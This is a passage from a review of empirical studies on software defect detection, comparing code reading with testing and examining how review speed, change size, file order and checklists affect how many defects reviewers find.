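Most of these experiments compared reading with testing. Researchers took programs with known defects, had people read some and test others, and counted the defects each person reported. Lott and Rombach (1996) surveyed four such experiments in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*. In the two from the 1970s, reading did no better than testing.

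### Two early experiments

Hetzel (1976) recruited 39 students and professionals who averaged more than three years of programming experience. They looked for defects in three programs of 64, 164 and 170 statements, using a different method on each: disciplined reading, testing from the specification alone, and testing from the specification and the code together. Participants earned $75 to $200, depending on how well they did, and had at most 3.5 or 4.5 hours per program.

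Hetzel's readers found fewer defects than his testers, and the two kinds of testing found about the same number. Results varied more between programs than between methods.

*A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections* (Myers, 1978) reports an experiment in which 59 experienced professionals looked for defects in one 63-statement program. The program rearranges text into lines of limited length and had 15 known defects. Sixteen people tested it using only its specification, and another 16 tested it with both the specification and the code. The other 27 worked in teams of three, reading the code separately and then meeting for up to 90 minutes.

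On average, Myers's participants found about a third of the defects, and the number found did not differ significantly between the three methods. A team of three readers found about as many as one tester and took more time. The teams were the most experienced of the three groups, because Myers could not find enough people who knew both the programming language and walkthroughs to balance the groups. He got the best results by pooling the findings of two people who had worked separately.

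### Basili and Selby's experiment

Basili and Selby ran the most detailed of these experiments, with the 74 participants and 34 defects described in the first section. They used four programs of 145 to 365 lines: Myers's text formatter, a bibliography database that Hetzel had used, a routine for plotting points on a grid, and the program for storing short lists.

Each participant worked on three programs, reading one and testing the other two by different methods. Everyone in a group worked on the same program on the same day, so that nobody could tell others about its defects before they had seen it. The 32 professionals wrote ground-support software for satellites and had an average of ten years' experience. They had mostly used functional testing, and Selby gave them a four-hour tutorial on all three methods.

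The professionals found an average of 5.1 defects per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. The programs had different numbers of defects, so the percentage of defects found is more informative. Calculated from the differences that Basili and Selby report, these percentages were about 60 for reading, 50 for functional testing and 39 for structural testing. Reading's lead over the average of the other two was 16 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 22. The three methods took about the same time, so extra time does not explain reading's lead.

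NASA's *A comparison of software verification techniques* (1985), which appears to cover the same professionals, concluded that reading found the most errors at the lowest cost. The results from the 42 students don't support such a general conclusion. Their detection rates work out to about 49 percent for reading, 58 percent for functional testing and 43 percent for structural testing. In the first group of students, reading and functional testing were statistically equal, and both beat structural testing. The second group, which had only 13 people, showed no significant differences.

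Hetzel's readers may have done worse because they lacked practice. Hetzel introduced his participants to the methods but gave them no practice, while Basili and Selby's participants did exercises and took a pretest. Basili and Selby suggested instead that Hetzel's readers did worse because they read in a different way. But according to Lott and Rombach, Hetzel's readers used a method very close to stepwise abstraction, the method Basili and Selby taught.

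### Failures that testers saw and did not report

Testers still have to notice that the output is wrong, even though the computer does part of the work. Basili and Selby's testers often failed to notice (see the first section).

For every 100 defects in the programs they tested, the results were roughly as follows:

- 32 never affected the output, because the tests did not trigger them.
- 20 affected the output, but the tester did not report them.
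- 48 affected the output, and the tester reported them.

Of the 52 defects that testers missed, 20 had been visible to them. Better tests would have helped only with the other 32.

Hetzel's testers did worse, noticing only about half of the failures their tests had produced. Myers also found that his experienced participants overlooked many visible failures and mostly tried conventional inputs, neglecting unusual ones.

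Someone who approves software after glancing at a demonstration, or at output from tests that another person or an AI system wrote, could easily miss more defects than Basili and Selby's testers did. Those testers chose the inputs themselves, had the specification in front of them when they checked the output, and had no task other than finding defects.

### How well people judged their own work

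The first section mentioned that the professionals estimated their detection rate at 75 percent on average, when it was 50 percent.

People's estimates of how well they had done correlated with their actual performance, at 0.57 overall. The correlation was 0.79 for readers and 0.57 for structural testers, and there was none for functional testers. Basili and Selby took this to mean that readers were more certain of how effective they had been. Readers have to work out what each part of the program does, so they presumably know which parts remained unclear, whereas functional testers never see the code and have little way of telling what their tests left out.

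However, a high correlation doesn't mean the estimates were accurate. Suppose one reader finds 30 percent of the defects and estimates 55 percent, while another finds 60 percent and estimates 85 percent. Their estimates correlate perfectly with their results, but both are 25 percentage points too high. A manager could use such estimates to decide which program needs a second reading, but not whether a program is ready for release.

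The professionals preferred functional testing because they felt it was the most effective method, although they had just found more defects by reading. They had used functional testing for years, so familiarity may have made it seem more effective than it was.

### Which defects each method found

Two people who each find half of the defects may not find the same ones. Basili and Selby sorted the defects in their study into six classes and calculated the detection rate for each class. The four classes in this table account for 30 of the 34 defects.

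| Class of defect | Number | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface: a wrong assumption about something outside the routine | 13 | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Computation: a wrong calculation | 8 | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Control: the program takes the wrong path | 7 | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Initialization: a wrong starting value | 2 | 65% | 75% | 46% |

Readers found significantly more interface defects than either group of testers, and functional testers found significantly more control defects than the other two groups. Three other defects involved the misuse of a data structure, and each method found less than 30 percent of those. The last defect was a misspelled error message, "word to long", which about 17 percent of the readers and 8 percent of the testers reported.

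A defect in the bibliography database shows how such differences can arise. The program uses the key "ZZZ" to mark the end of the input, so it ignores a real record with that key and every record after it. A tester working from the specification has no particular reason to try "ZZZ", but a reader will see it in the code and may ask what happens if a real record uses it.

The other defect concerns a request to replace a record that doesn't exist. The specification requires the program to print a message and ignore the request, but the program adds the record. A functional tester who goes through the error conditions in the specification will try this case and see the result, while a reader has to follow the program's branches correctly to find the defect.

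Structural testing did surprisingly badly on control defects, given that its testers executed nearly every statement.

Readers' lead on interface defects may depend heavily on a single mistake, because four of the 13 came from an inconsistency in the list program about which counter value means an empty list. The experiment with event-driven Java software, described in the second section, provides some independent support for the other differences. In that experiment too, readers found computation defects most easily, and functional testers found control defects most easily.

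### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Kamsties and Lott (1995) repeated the experiment twice in Germany, with 27 students and then with 23. Their three C programs had 260 to 282 lines each, with 11 to 14 defects each in the second run. In that run, the share of failures students observed did not differ significantly between the three methods, and the average was again about 50 percent.

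Kamsties and Lott also had participants locate the cause of each failure in the code. Readers needed very little extra time for this, as Basili and Selby had expected. But the readers had taken so long to find the problems that functional testers were still faster overall.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (1997), Roper, Wood and Miller had 47 students use the same three methods on small C programs and found the methods broadly similar in effectiveness.

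The largest set of repetitions came from Spain and Uruguay. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) combined eight runs of the experiment, with 455 students in total. Equivalence partitioning is a form of functional testing, and branch testing is a form of structural testing that tries to exercise both outcomes of every decision. The three C programs had 146 to 209 lines and seven defects each. Six of the eight runs included code reading.

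In these runs, reading lost badly. The average was 79 percent for equivalence partitioning, 78 percent for branch testing and 47 percent for reading.

But the researchers scored testers and readers differently. They credited testers with any defect that their inputs would make visible, whether or not the testers noticed the failure, but credited readers only with defects they reported. If these students reported 70 percent of visible failures, as Basili and Selby's testers did, the 79 percent for equivalence partitioning would drop to about 56 percent, and its lead over reading would shrink from 32 points to about 9.

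Under the same scoring, reading would not have beaten testing in the earlier experiment by Basili and Selby. The tests that the professionals wrote made 62 percent of the defects visible, slightly more than the roughly 60 percent they reported when reading.

The available rates are in the table below. Where a study gives only an overall figure or a ranking, the table shows that instead.

| Experiment | Participants | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
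|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hetzel | 39 students and professionals | Fewest found | More than reading | More than reading, using a mix of functional and structural testing |
| Myers | 59 professionals | About 33% overall, for teams of three | About 33% overall | About 33% overall |
| Basili and Selby, professionals | 32 | About 60% | About 50% | About 39% |
| Basili and Selby, students | 42 | About 49% | About 58% | About 43% |
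| Kamsties and Lott, second run | 23 students | About 50% overall | About 50% overall | About 50% overall |
| Roper and colleagues | 47 students | Broadly similar | Broadly similar | Broadly similar |
| Juristo and colleagues | 455 students, of whom 348 were in runs that included reading | 47% | 79% made visible | 78% made visible |

Students no longer found more defects by reading than by testing, but the share they found by reading fell only slightly, from about 49 percent in the 1980s to 47 percent in the runs that Juristo and colleagues combined. The results for testing varied much more, partly because of how the researchers scored it.

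Another change may have put the later readers at a disadvantage. Basili and Selby gave readers the specification and the code together. Kamsties and Lott, and later Juristo and colleagues, made readers write their own description of the program before giving them the official specification. A reader who knows what the program should do can look for departures from it straight away, but may also see what the specification has led them to expect. None of these experiments compared the two arrangements, so it is hard to know how much the order mattered.

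The professionals' greater experience may also explain why they read better than the students. But the two groups did not work on exactly the same programs, and that alone could have made a large difference.

### Differences between programs

Basili and Selby's averages for each program differ more than their averages for each method. These are the detection rates for all three methods combined:

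| Program | Lines | Defects | Professionals | First student group | Second student group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 147 | 7 | 75% | 61% | not used |
| Plotting | 145 | 6 | not used | 58% | 55% |
| Text formatter | 169 | 9 | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| Bibliography database | 365 | 12 | 28% | not used | 28% |

Lott and Rombach give six defects for the list program rather than seven, but the professionals' overall average comes to 50 percent only if there were seven.

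The professionals' average scores differed by about 22 percentage points between the best and worst methods, and by 46 points between the easiest and hardest programs. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the program accounts for nearly half of the variation in their scores, and the method for about a tenth.

The bibliography database was the longest program, which may be why people found so few of its defects. But it also had the most defects, and they were of different kinds from those in the list program. Four programs are too few to separate these explanations.

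The detection rate for a program also depends on what the researchers count as a defect. Myers listed 15 defects in the text formatter, and his participants found about five of them. Basili and Selby left out some of the more controversial ones and listed nine, and their professionals found an average of 4.2. The two groups found similar numbers of defects, but the detection rate was about 33 percent in Myers's study and 47 percent in Basili and Selby's.

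Juristo and colleagues tried to control for the kind of defect by giving every program the same seven classes of defect, but the programs were still not equivalent. Reading did only slightly worse than testing on a program that implements a tree, and much worse on the other two. One of those two was very similar to the tree program in purpose and size, so they suspected that the tree program's particular defects were easier to spot.

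They also found that two defects of the same class could be easy to find in one program and hard in another. Readers tended to find missing error messages more easily than misspelled ones, and wrong conditions more easily than missing ones, but these tendencies varied from run to run. Classes such as "control" and "computation" describe what is wrong with the code, but not how much a reader has to understand to notice it. The class averages from Basili and Selby's experiment therefore predict poorly whether someone will find a particular defect.

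### Differences between people

Some of Basili and Selby's participants found every defect in a program and others found none. The standard deviation was 27 percentage points, so scores of 25 and 75 percent were both ordinary. Part of this spread came from differences between the programs and methods. Each person read only one program, so someone with a low score may have been a poor reader or had the hard program.

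Hetzel found that his best participants did two to three times as well as his worst. Myers also reported very large variation among participants. Everyone in his experiment worked on the same program, so differences in program difficulty cannot explain it.

In most of these experiments, experience was a weak predictor of how many defects a person found. Among Basili and Selby's participants, years of professional experience had a correlation of 0.22 with the number of defects found, so experience accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. Myers found no large correlation with testing experience or with performance on a pretest, and Kamsties and Lott found none with their measures of experience. In Hetzel's experiment, however, people who had taken more computer science courses found more defects.

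Relying on one reviewer is therefore a considerable risk. Even if an organisation's reviewers find half of the defects on average, the one who reads a particular program may find far fewer, and the organisation can't reliably tell this from the reviewer's experience or confidence.

### How far the conditions resemble ordinary reviewing

The programs in these experiments were all short and self-contained, and a session typically lasted a few hours. Basili and Selby's professionals spent an average of 2.75 hours on each program, a long time for 150 to 350 lines. In a larger system, a reader may have to understand code in many other files to notice a defect, and the experiments provide no evidence of how well people do that.

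Basili and Selby used code without comments, which they describe as a worst case for readers. Good comments would probably have raised the detection rate, but comments that describe what the programmer intended rather than what the code does might have lowered it.

Other conditions made the task easier than ordinary reviewing. The participants had a written specification, recent training in the method and no other work to do during the session. They also knew they were looking for defects, and there were many to find. Basili and Selby's four programs had 34 defects in 826 lines, or 41 per KLOC. Lott and Rombach advise experimenters against using too few defects, because participants may then find none. Outside an experiment, a reviewer may read several correct changes before a defective one, and may be reading less carefully by then.

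Basili and Selby also did not report how many false alarms their readers raised, so it is hard to know how much work colleagues would have had checking the reports.

Most of the later participants were students, and their motivation varied. At two of the Spanish universities, the exercise hardly affected students' grades, and some of the testing results were unusually low. Students at one of those two universities worked in pairs, so the 47 percent average for reading includes some results from pairs.

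## Does reading more slowly, or reading less code at a time, find more defects?

Reading more slowly probably helps, and reviewers find a larger share of the defects in small changes than in large ones. But the best-known studies behind rules on review speed and size measured defects found per thousand lines, and that number can fall in fast or long reviews even when reviewers find just as large a share of the defects.

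The review rate is the number of lines a reviewer examines per hour. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study read about 80 lines an hour and still missed about 40 percent of the defects, so a low review rate doesn't guarantee a high detection rate.

### What slow reading costs

For systems code, Fagan told managers to plan on 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 lines an hour for the meeting. At those rates, a thousand lines take each person 8 hours of preparation and 6.7 hours of meetings. That is about 59 person-hours for a team of four, and Fagan allowed another 16 hours for repairs. He limited meetings to two hours, enough to cover 300 lines, so a thousand lines need four meetings.

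The Aetna team worked much faster. The table applies both sets of rates to a team of four, although Aetna's teams varied in size.

| Code inspection | Systems code | Aetna's program |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, lines per hour | 125 | 709 |
| Meeting, lines per hour | 150 | 539 |
| Preparation, person-hours per thousand lines | 32 | 6 |
| Meeting, person-hours per thousand lines | 27 | 7 |
| **Total person-hours per thousand lines** | **59** | **13** |

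Fagan described inspection rates at Aetna as four to six times faster than those for systems programming. Yet the Aetna inspections found 82 percent of the known errors, compared with about two-thirds in his systems example. This suggests that a sensible number of lines per hour depends on the code. It is poor evidence that speed does no harm, because a business program in COBOL is presumably easier to follow than part of an operating system. Fagan offered his own rates as a starting point, for projects to replace with figures from their own history.

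Slow reading takes more time when there is more code to review, including code that AI systems write, so reviewers have a strong incentive to hurry. In *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, Paulk (2005) found that even organisations that review consistently may exceed the recommended rates.

### Field data on speed and length

*An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) covers 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory between 1987 and 1990. The laboratory limited meetings to two hours and advised moderators to cover at most 40 pages, so teams with more pages generally had to go faster, and they found fewer defects per page. The paper also cites a 1981 report by Buck of IBM, who found that inspectors caught fewer defects when they had more code to inspect.

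The average inspection at the laboratory covered 35 pages and found 17 defects. The total number of defects found can rise even when the number per page falls. If a team finds 0.6 defects per page in 20 pages and 0.4 per page in 40 pages, it finds 12 defects in the shorter document and 16 in the longer one. Only 34 of the 203 inspections were of code, and defects per page differed between kinds of document, so the mix of documents may also have contributed to the trend.

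Much of today's advice comes from a study at Cisco that SmartBear, a company selling a code review tool, published in 2006. SmartBear's founder told Dr. Dobb's that 50 developers had carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months. They used the company's tool and held no meetings. SmartBear reported in CM Crossroads that the number of defects found per thousand lines dropped sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines, and it recommended a limit of 200 to 400. The blogger Conley quotes the study as finding that 87 percent of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per thousand lines than average.

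Nobody knew how many defects the Cisco code contained, so SmartBear couldn't calculate what share of them the reviewers found. This is a bigger problem than SmartBear's commercial interest in the subject.

### How the number per thousand lines can mislead

A chart of defects found per thousand lines against the number of lines reviewed will fall steeply even if reviewers record the same number of defects in every review, because the number of lines is on one axis and in the denominator of the other. For example, reviewers who record three defects in every review find 30 defects per thousand lines in a change of 100 lines, 10 in a change of 300 lines and 5 in a change of 600 lines. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) urge caution about an earlier study for this reason in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*.

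According to Conley, reviewers in the Cisco study found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour. At five defects an hour, someone reading 200 lines an hour finds 25 per thousand lines, and someone reading 500 finds 10. The slower reader may be finding defects that the faster one would miss. But defects also take time to investigate and write up, so code with more defects slows its reader down, which could also explain the difference.

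For example, a reviewer might read two 200-line changes, one with ten defects and one with two, and find half the defects in each. Reading either change takes 30 minutes, and checking and describing each defect found takes another 6 minutes.

| | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 10 | 2 |
| Defects found | 5 | 1 |
| Total time | 60 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Lines per hour | 200 | 333 |
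| Defects found per thousand lines | 25 | 5 |
| **Detection rate** | **50%** | **50%** |

The slower review appears to be five times as good, but the reviewer did equally well in both.

Large changes also tend to differ in kind from small ones. A change of 1,000 lines may consist mostly of code that a programmer moved from one file to another, with few new defects. Earlier testing can also leave fewer defects for inspectors to find. In company data published by the trade site iSixSigma, inspectors found twice as many defects in untested code as in tested code, though they may have read both equally carefully.

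### Better evidence on speed

Measuring the share of defects found avoids part of this problem, because a program with more defects also has a larger denominator. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) studied two sets of programs, 371 and 246, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers write a series of small programs, review their own work, and record their time and every defect they find. Their statistical models accounted for differences in ability between developers and several other factors. Slower reviews still removed a larger share of the defects, and developers who read at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code.

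This is the best support for a limit near 200 lines an hour, though it concerns people checking small programs they had just written. A colleague may need more time, because they have to work out what the author already knows. The total also came from defects the developers found later, when they compiled and tested the programs, so it left out any they never found.

Laitenberger and colleagues studied 340 reviews of specifications, designs and code at Lucent, a telecommunications company. They estimated separately how document size and preparation time affected the number of defects found, rather than dividing one by the other. Preparation time mattered more than size. Size had only a limited effect on how long people prepared, so longer documents generally got less time per page.

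Extra preparation brought diminishing returns. Laitenberger and colleagues modelled this as

defects found = a × (preparation time)^b, with b between 0 and 1

If b were 0.5, a team that found 10 defects in 4 hours would find about 14 in 8 hours and 20 in 16 hours. But preparation time was the total for all reviewers, so doubling it could mean adding people rather than reading more slowly.

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) had 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, review the same three changes to a text editor, so differences in the code could not explain differences in how many defects they found. The changes contained 22 known defects, most of them seeded. Participants could take as long as they liked, and review time was the strongest predictor of how many defects they found. Each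 additional 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect.

Even here, conscientious people may both take longer and read better, and people who find more defects take longer because they have more to write up. Neither Kemerer and Paulk nor Baum and colleagues assigned reading speeds at random, so the benefit of slowing down a particular reviewer is uncertain. The evidence also shows no sharp drop in defect detection at 200 lines an hour.

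### Small and large changes

Baum and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of sizes, because they knew how many defects each change contained.

| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown to the reviewer | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Average time, minutes | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| Approximate lines per hour | 220 | 1,230 | 520 |
| Known defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| **Detection rate** | **59%** | **35%** | **35%** |

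The small change might simply have contained easier defects. To check this, Baum and colleagues put the same kind of defect, a call that passes two values in the wrong order, in both the small change and one of the large ones. In the small change, a method for moving a column expects the old position and then the new one, but the call passes the new position first. Of the 50 participants, 76 percent found this defect, while 38 percent and 32 percent found the two similar defects in the large change.

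Reviewers also read the large changes faster, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of speed. The small change always came first, as a warm-up, rather than in random order. Participants were less tired when they reviewed it, but they were also new to the code and the review tool.

Changes A and B had the same detection rate, though participants read A more than twice as fast. Change A contained a lot of moved code, while change B had more complicated logic. A reading-speed rule in lines per hour would not account for this difference.

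The swapped values are a delocalized defect, one that a reader can find only by combining information from different parts of the code. The method and the call to it fit on one short page in the small change, but in a large change the reader may have to remember one while scrolling to the other. People with better working memory, which holds information while a person is using it, found somewhat more delocalized defects (a correlation of 0.24), though many people with high memory scores still missed them. For other defects, the correlation was almost exactly zero.

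Splitting a large change into smaller ones should help if its parts are unrelated. If they depend on each other, splitting could put a method in one review and a faulty call to it in the next, and a reviewer would have to remember the method for days rather than minutes.

### First and last files

Review tools usually list the files in a change alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined pull requests (proposed changes) from 138 Java projects on GitHub. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test.

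Review comments don't always identify defects, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave 106 participants a code change with five files of about 50 lines each and didn't mention that the first and last files each contained a defect. In one of these files, the code gave no discount to customers at membership level 2, although levels 2 to 4 should get 10 percent off. In the other, a missing "break" statement made the program charge UK customers twice the correct shipping cost. About half of the participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest saw them the other way round.

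| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the missing "break" could easily be due to chance, but the difference for the discount rule probably isn't. Fregnan and colleagues report the discount rule result as 64 percent lower odds of finding the defect, where the odds are the number of people who found it divided by the number who didn't. This is the same result as the drop of 25 percentage points in the detection rate, though it sounds larger.

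Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most nevertheless said afterwards that a file's position had not affected whether they found the defects. The change was only about 250 lines, so keeping to SmartBear's recommended length would not have prevented the problem.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that a given file received any comment fell by about 8.7 percent. Ten more files would therefore cut the odds by about 60 percent. The decline is gradual, so the model doesn't identify a number of files at which reviewers stop commenting.

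A file's position had much less to do with later bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as defective if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, 56.7 percent of files in first position were defective, compared with 61.5 percent of those in thirtieth. The rate was above 60 percent for pull requests with two or three files, 35 percent for those with ten, and above 59 percent for those with more than twenty.

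These figures don't measure how well anyone reviewed the code, although they seem to contradict the advice to keep changes small. Rahman and colleagues identified bug fixes from words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' descriptions. A later fix may repair a defect that was in the file long before the review, and small pull requests may involve files that programmers repair often.

### How long a reviewer can concentrate

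According to Conley's summary of the Cisco study, reviewers started finding fewer defects after about an hour, half of Fagan's two-hour limit. Teams talking in a meeting may well tire at a different rate than individuals reading on a screen.

Baum and colleagues' participants did their two large reviews one after the other. The researchers varied which change came first, so the second was not harder on average. Participants spent 30 minutes on the first review and 21 on the second, and their detection rate fell from about 39 to 31 percent. They found slightly more defects per hour in the second, which suggests that they stopped too soon rather than became slower at finding defects. These results exclude another 37 people who gave up during one of the large reviews, so reviewers in general may be less persistent than the ones who finished.

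## Do checklists and guided reading methods help?

Telling reviewers what kind of defect to look for can greatly raise the share of those defects they find. Giving them a detailed checklist as well has made little measurable difference in most experiments. Methods in which reviewers produce something, such as a set of tests, have done better. But most of that evidence comes from small experiments on requirements documents (descriptions of what a program should do) rather than on code.

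### What is on a checklist

A checklist is a list of questions for the reviewer to answer about the material. These three come from the examples that Fagan printed in 1976:

- Are all increment counts properly initialized (0 or 1)?
- Is the correct condition tested?
- Are all required parameters passed set correctly?

The first question could lead a reader to the inconsistent counter in Basili and Selby's list program. The second applies to the price function, whose loop condition is wrong. The third applies to Baum and colleagues' experiment, where a call passes two values in the wrong order. In each case the reader still has to work out whether the code is correct. For example, a reader could see that the call passes two values, answer "yes", and never check their order.

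Fagan used checklists because he thought that telling people to look for errors doesn't make them good at finding them. He wanted inspectors to concentrate on the most frequent and most expensive types of error, and to know the clues that usually reveal each type. To build a list, a team would inspect a representative piece of work, sort the errors by type and cause, and note what had revealed them. The team would revise the list as it gained experience.

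This approach depends on knowing which errors are common in the work being inspected. In one of Fagan's examples, 31 percent of the errors in a group of modules concerned connections between parts of the program, compared with the usual 18 percent. Inspectors who divided their time according to the usual proportions would have spent too little of it on those connections.

### Ways of guiding a reader

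In unguided reading, which researchers call "ad hoc", every reviewer looks for any kind of defect in whatever way seems best. Reviewers with a checklist do much the same, but with questions to prompt them. David Parnas and David Weiss criticised Fagan's inspections because individual reviewers had neither specific responsibilities nor a systematic way of meeting them. They proposed giving each reviewer a particular purpose and a specialised questionnaire.

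*Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* (Basili, 1997) describes scenario-based reading, which develops that idea. The reader follows a procedure for building something from the document, such as a model or a set of tests, and answers questions while building it. In one version, each team member looks for a different class of defect. In another, perspective-based reading, each member reads from the point of view of someone who will have to use the document.

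Suppose the requirements for an online shop include the sentence "Orders over $50 ship free". Three readers might work on it as follows:

1. The tester writes tests for orders of $49, $50 and $51. The tester then asks whether the $50 is before or after discounts, and finds that the document doesn't say.
2. The designer sketches the parts of the program and the information that passes between them. The part that calculates shipping needs the customer's country, but no other part collects it.
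3. The user drafts a manual. On reaching the page about returns, the user finds no rule for an order that drops below $50 when the customer sends something back.

Basili gives the tester more specific questions than a general checklist would. For each requirement, the tester asks whether a programmer could reasonably interpret it differently, and whether another requirement would give a contradictory result for the same test. The tester can't easily skip this work, because others would notice the missing tests.

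In usage-based reading, the reader gets a list of tasks people will do with the software, such as paying for an order or changing a password, ranked by how much they matter to users. The reader traces each task through the document, starting with the most important. A reader who runs out of time has at least checked the tasks where a defect would do the most harm.

### Experiments with scenarios

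Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, compared unguided reading, a checklist and scenarios, with 48 graduate students as reviewers. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent in a follow-up paper with the same main title.

Each team of three inspected two requirements documents, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and one for a car's cruise control. Participants read alone for up to two hours, then met as a team to agree on a list of defects. The researchers had found 42 defects in the water-level document and 26 in the cruise-control document, none of them planted for the experiment.

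In teams that used scenarios, one member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions. The table gives the average detection rates for whole teams.

| Participants and document | Unguided | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
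| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios ranked first and the checklist last in every row. Porter and Votta reported that scenarios outperformed the other two methods combined by 16 percentage points among students (51 versus 35 percent) and 17 points among professionals (38 versus 21 percent). Among professionals, the checklist did worse than unguided reading by a statistically significant margin.

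However, all readers, including the "unguided" ones, received a classification of defects, with categories such as missing functions and inconsistent information. The checklist readers also received detailed questions. The experiment therefore compared a short description of what to look for with a longer one. A checklist might help more if the reader would otherwise have no guidance.

The advantage of scenarios is also less certain than it looks in the table. The professionals did only four inspections with each method, and one team did two of the four that used scenarios. Porter and Votta didn't let teams go back to another method after using scenarios, because the teams might have kept applying what they had learned. Porter and Votta concede that the teams that used only scenarios may have been more able. The same researchers ran both experiments on the same two documents, so the results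 may depend on how well their scenarios suited those documents.

Part of the gain probably came from dividing the work. Three people who look for different things tend to duplicate each other's findings less than three people with the same instructions. A person reading alone may therefore not improve as much as the team, which went from 21 to 38 percent.

Basili reports that the students who concentrated on a single class of defect still found other defects about as well as readers using the other methods did. This matters because Porter and Votta estimated that their scenarios covered only about half of the defects that the checklist covered.

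The students found more defects than the professionals with every method. Most of the text was in a formal notation based on tables. The students were taking a course in formal methods, so they may have been more comfortable with the notation, and a reading method can't make up for not understanding the document.

### Perspective-based reading at NASA

In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads a document as a tester, developer or user would. Basili and his colleagues compared this method with NASA's standard technique in two runs of an experiment at NASA, with 25 participants in all. Some documents described familiar systems, a cash machine and a parking garage, and others specified NASA's own ground-support software.

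Perspective-based reading was effective for both individuals and teams on documents about familiar subjects, but only for teams on NASA's own documents. Readers with different perspectives found different types of defect, which would explain how a team could improve when its members did not.

Basili thought that individuals might do better if the procedures suited NASA's documents more closely. Experienced readers may also have had a good way of reading such documents already, and the new procedure may have replaced it with one that was no better. He gives no detection rates for this experiment, so it adds support for dividing up the work but doesn't show how large the gain is.

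### Checklists in code inspections

*Testing the value of checklists in code inspections* (Hatton, 2008) analysed 308 inspections by industrial engineers over three years and found no evidence that checklists significantly improved them. Individuals found about 53 percent of the faults on average, close to the results of Basili and Selby's experiment, and teams of two found about 76 percent.

The rate at which individual engineers found faults varied by a factor of ten. With so much variation, a small benefit from checklists could go undetected, so Hatton's result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

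Experiments with students have had mixed results. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports that Oladele and Adedayo found that undergraduates with a checklist found more problems than unguided readers and raised half as many false alarms. Akinola and Osofisan found no significant difference in efficiency between checklist and unguided reading. Fewer false alarms could make a checklist worthwhile even if the detection rate stayed the same.

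### Asking for security defects, with and without a checklist

A security checklist gives reviewers specific items to check, but receiving one also tells them that security matters in the review. Braz and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two effects. They asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. The code contained two vulnerabilities. When a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

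Braz and colleagues assigned participants to four groups. The first received no special instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and received a definition of a vulnerability. The other two received the same instructions as the second, plus a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, adapted from a widely used list of 78, and the other had seven, all relevant to the code under review. Both included questions that pointed to the two vulnerabilities, and participants had to mark an answer to each question.

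| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 | Detection rate for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 12% |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) | 54% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) | 51% |
| The same, with 7 questions | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) | 57% |

Telling reviewers to look for security problems raised the detection rate from 12 to 54 percent, making it about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues describe these reviewers as eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

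Neither checklist made a significant further difference. But with about 40 people in each group, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a real improvement of 20 percentage points for one of the vulnerabilities, so the shorter list may still have a modest benefit. More than two-thirds of the people who opened the experiment left before the end, and people willing to work through a checklist may not be typical reviewers.

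The participants' explanations suggest why the instruction worked. Several who had received no instructions and missed the password in the log said they had been concentrating on other things, such as readability. People in the other groups knew from the start that security mattered. But among those told to look for security problems without a checklist, the most common explanation for missing MD5 was a lack of knowledge or experience. Even with a question directing them to the line that protects the passwords, reviewers still have to know that MD5 is unsafe.

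Braz and colleagues tried to remove every problem from the code except the two vulnerabilities, so their experiment couldn't measure whether reviewers told to look for security problems missed more of the ordinary defects. An organisation that tells reviewers to concentrate on security might find more vulnerabilities but fewer calculation errors.

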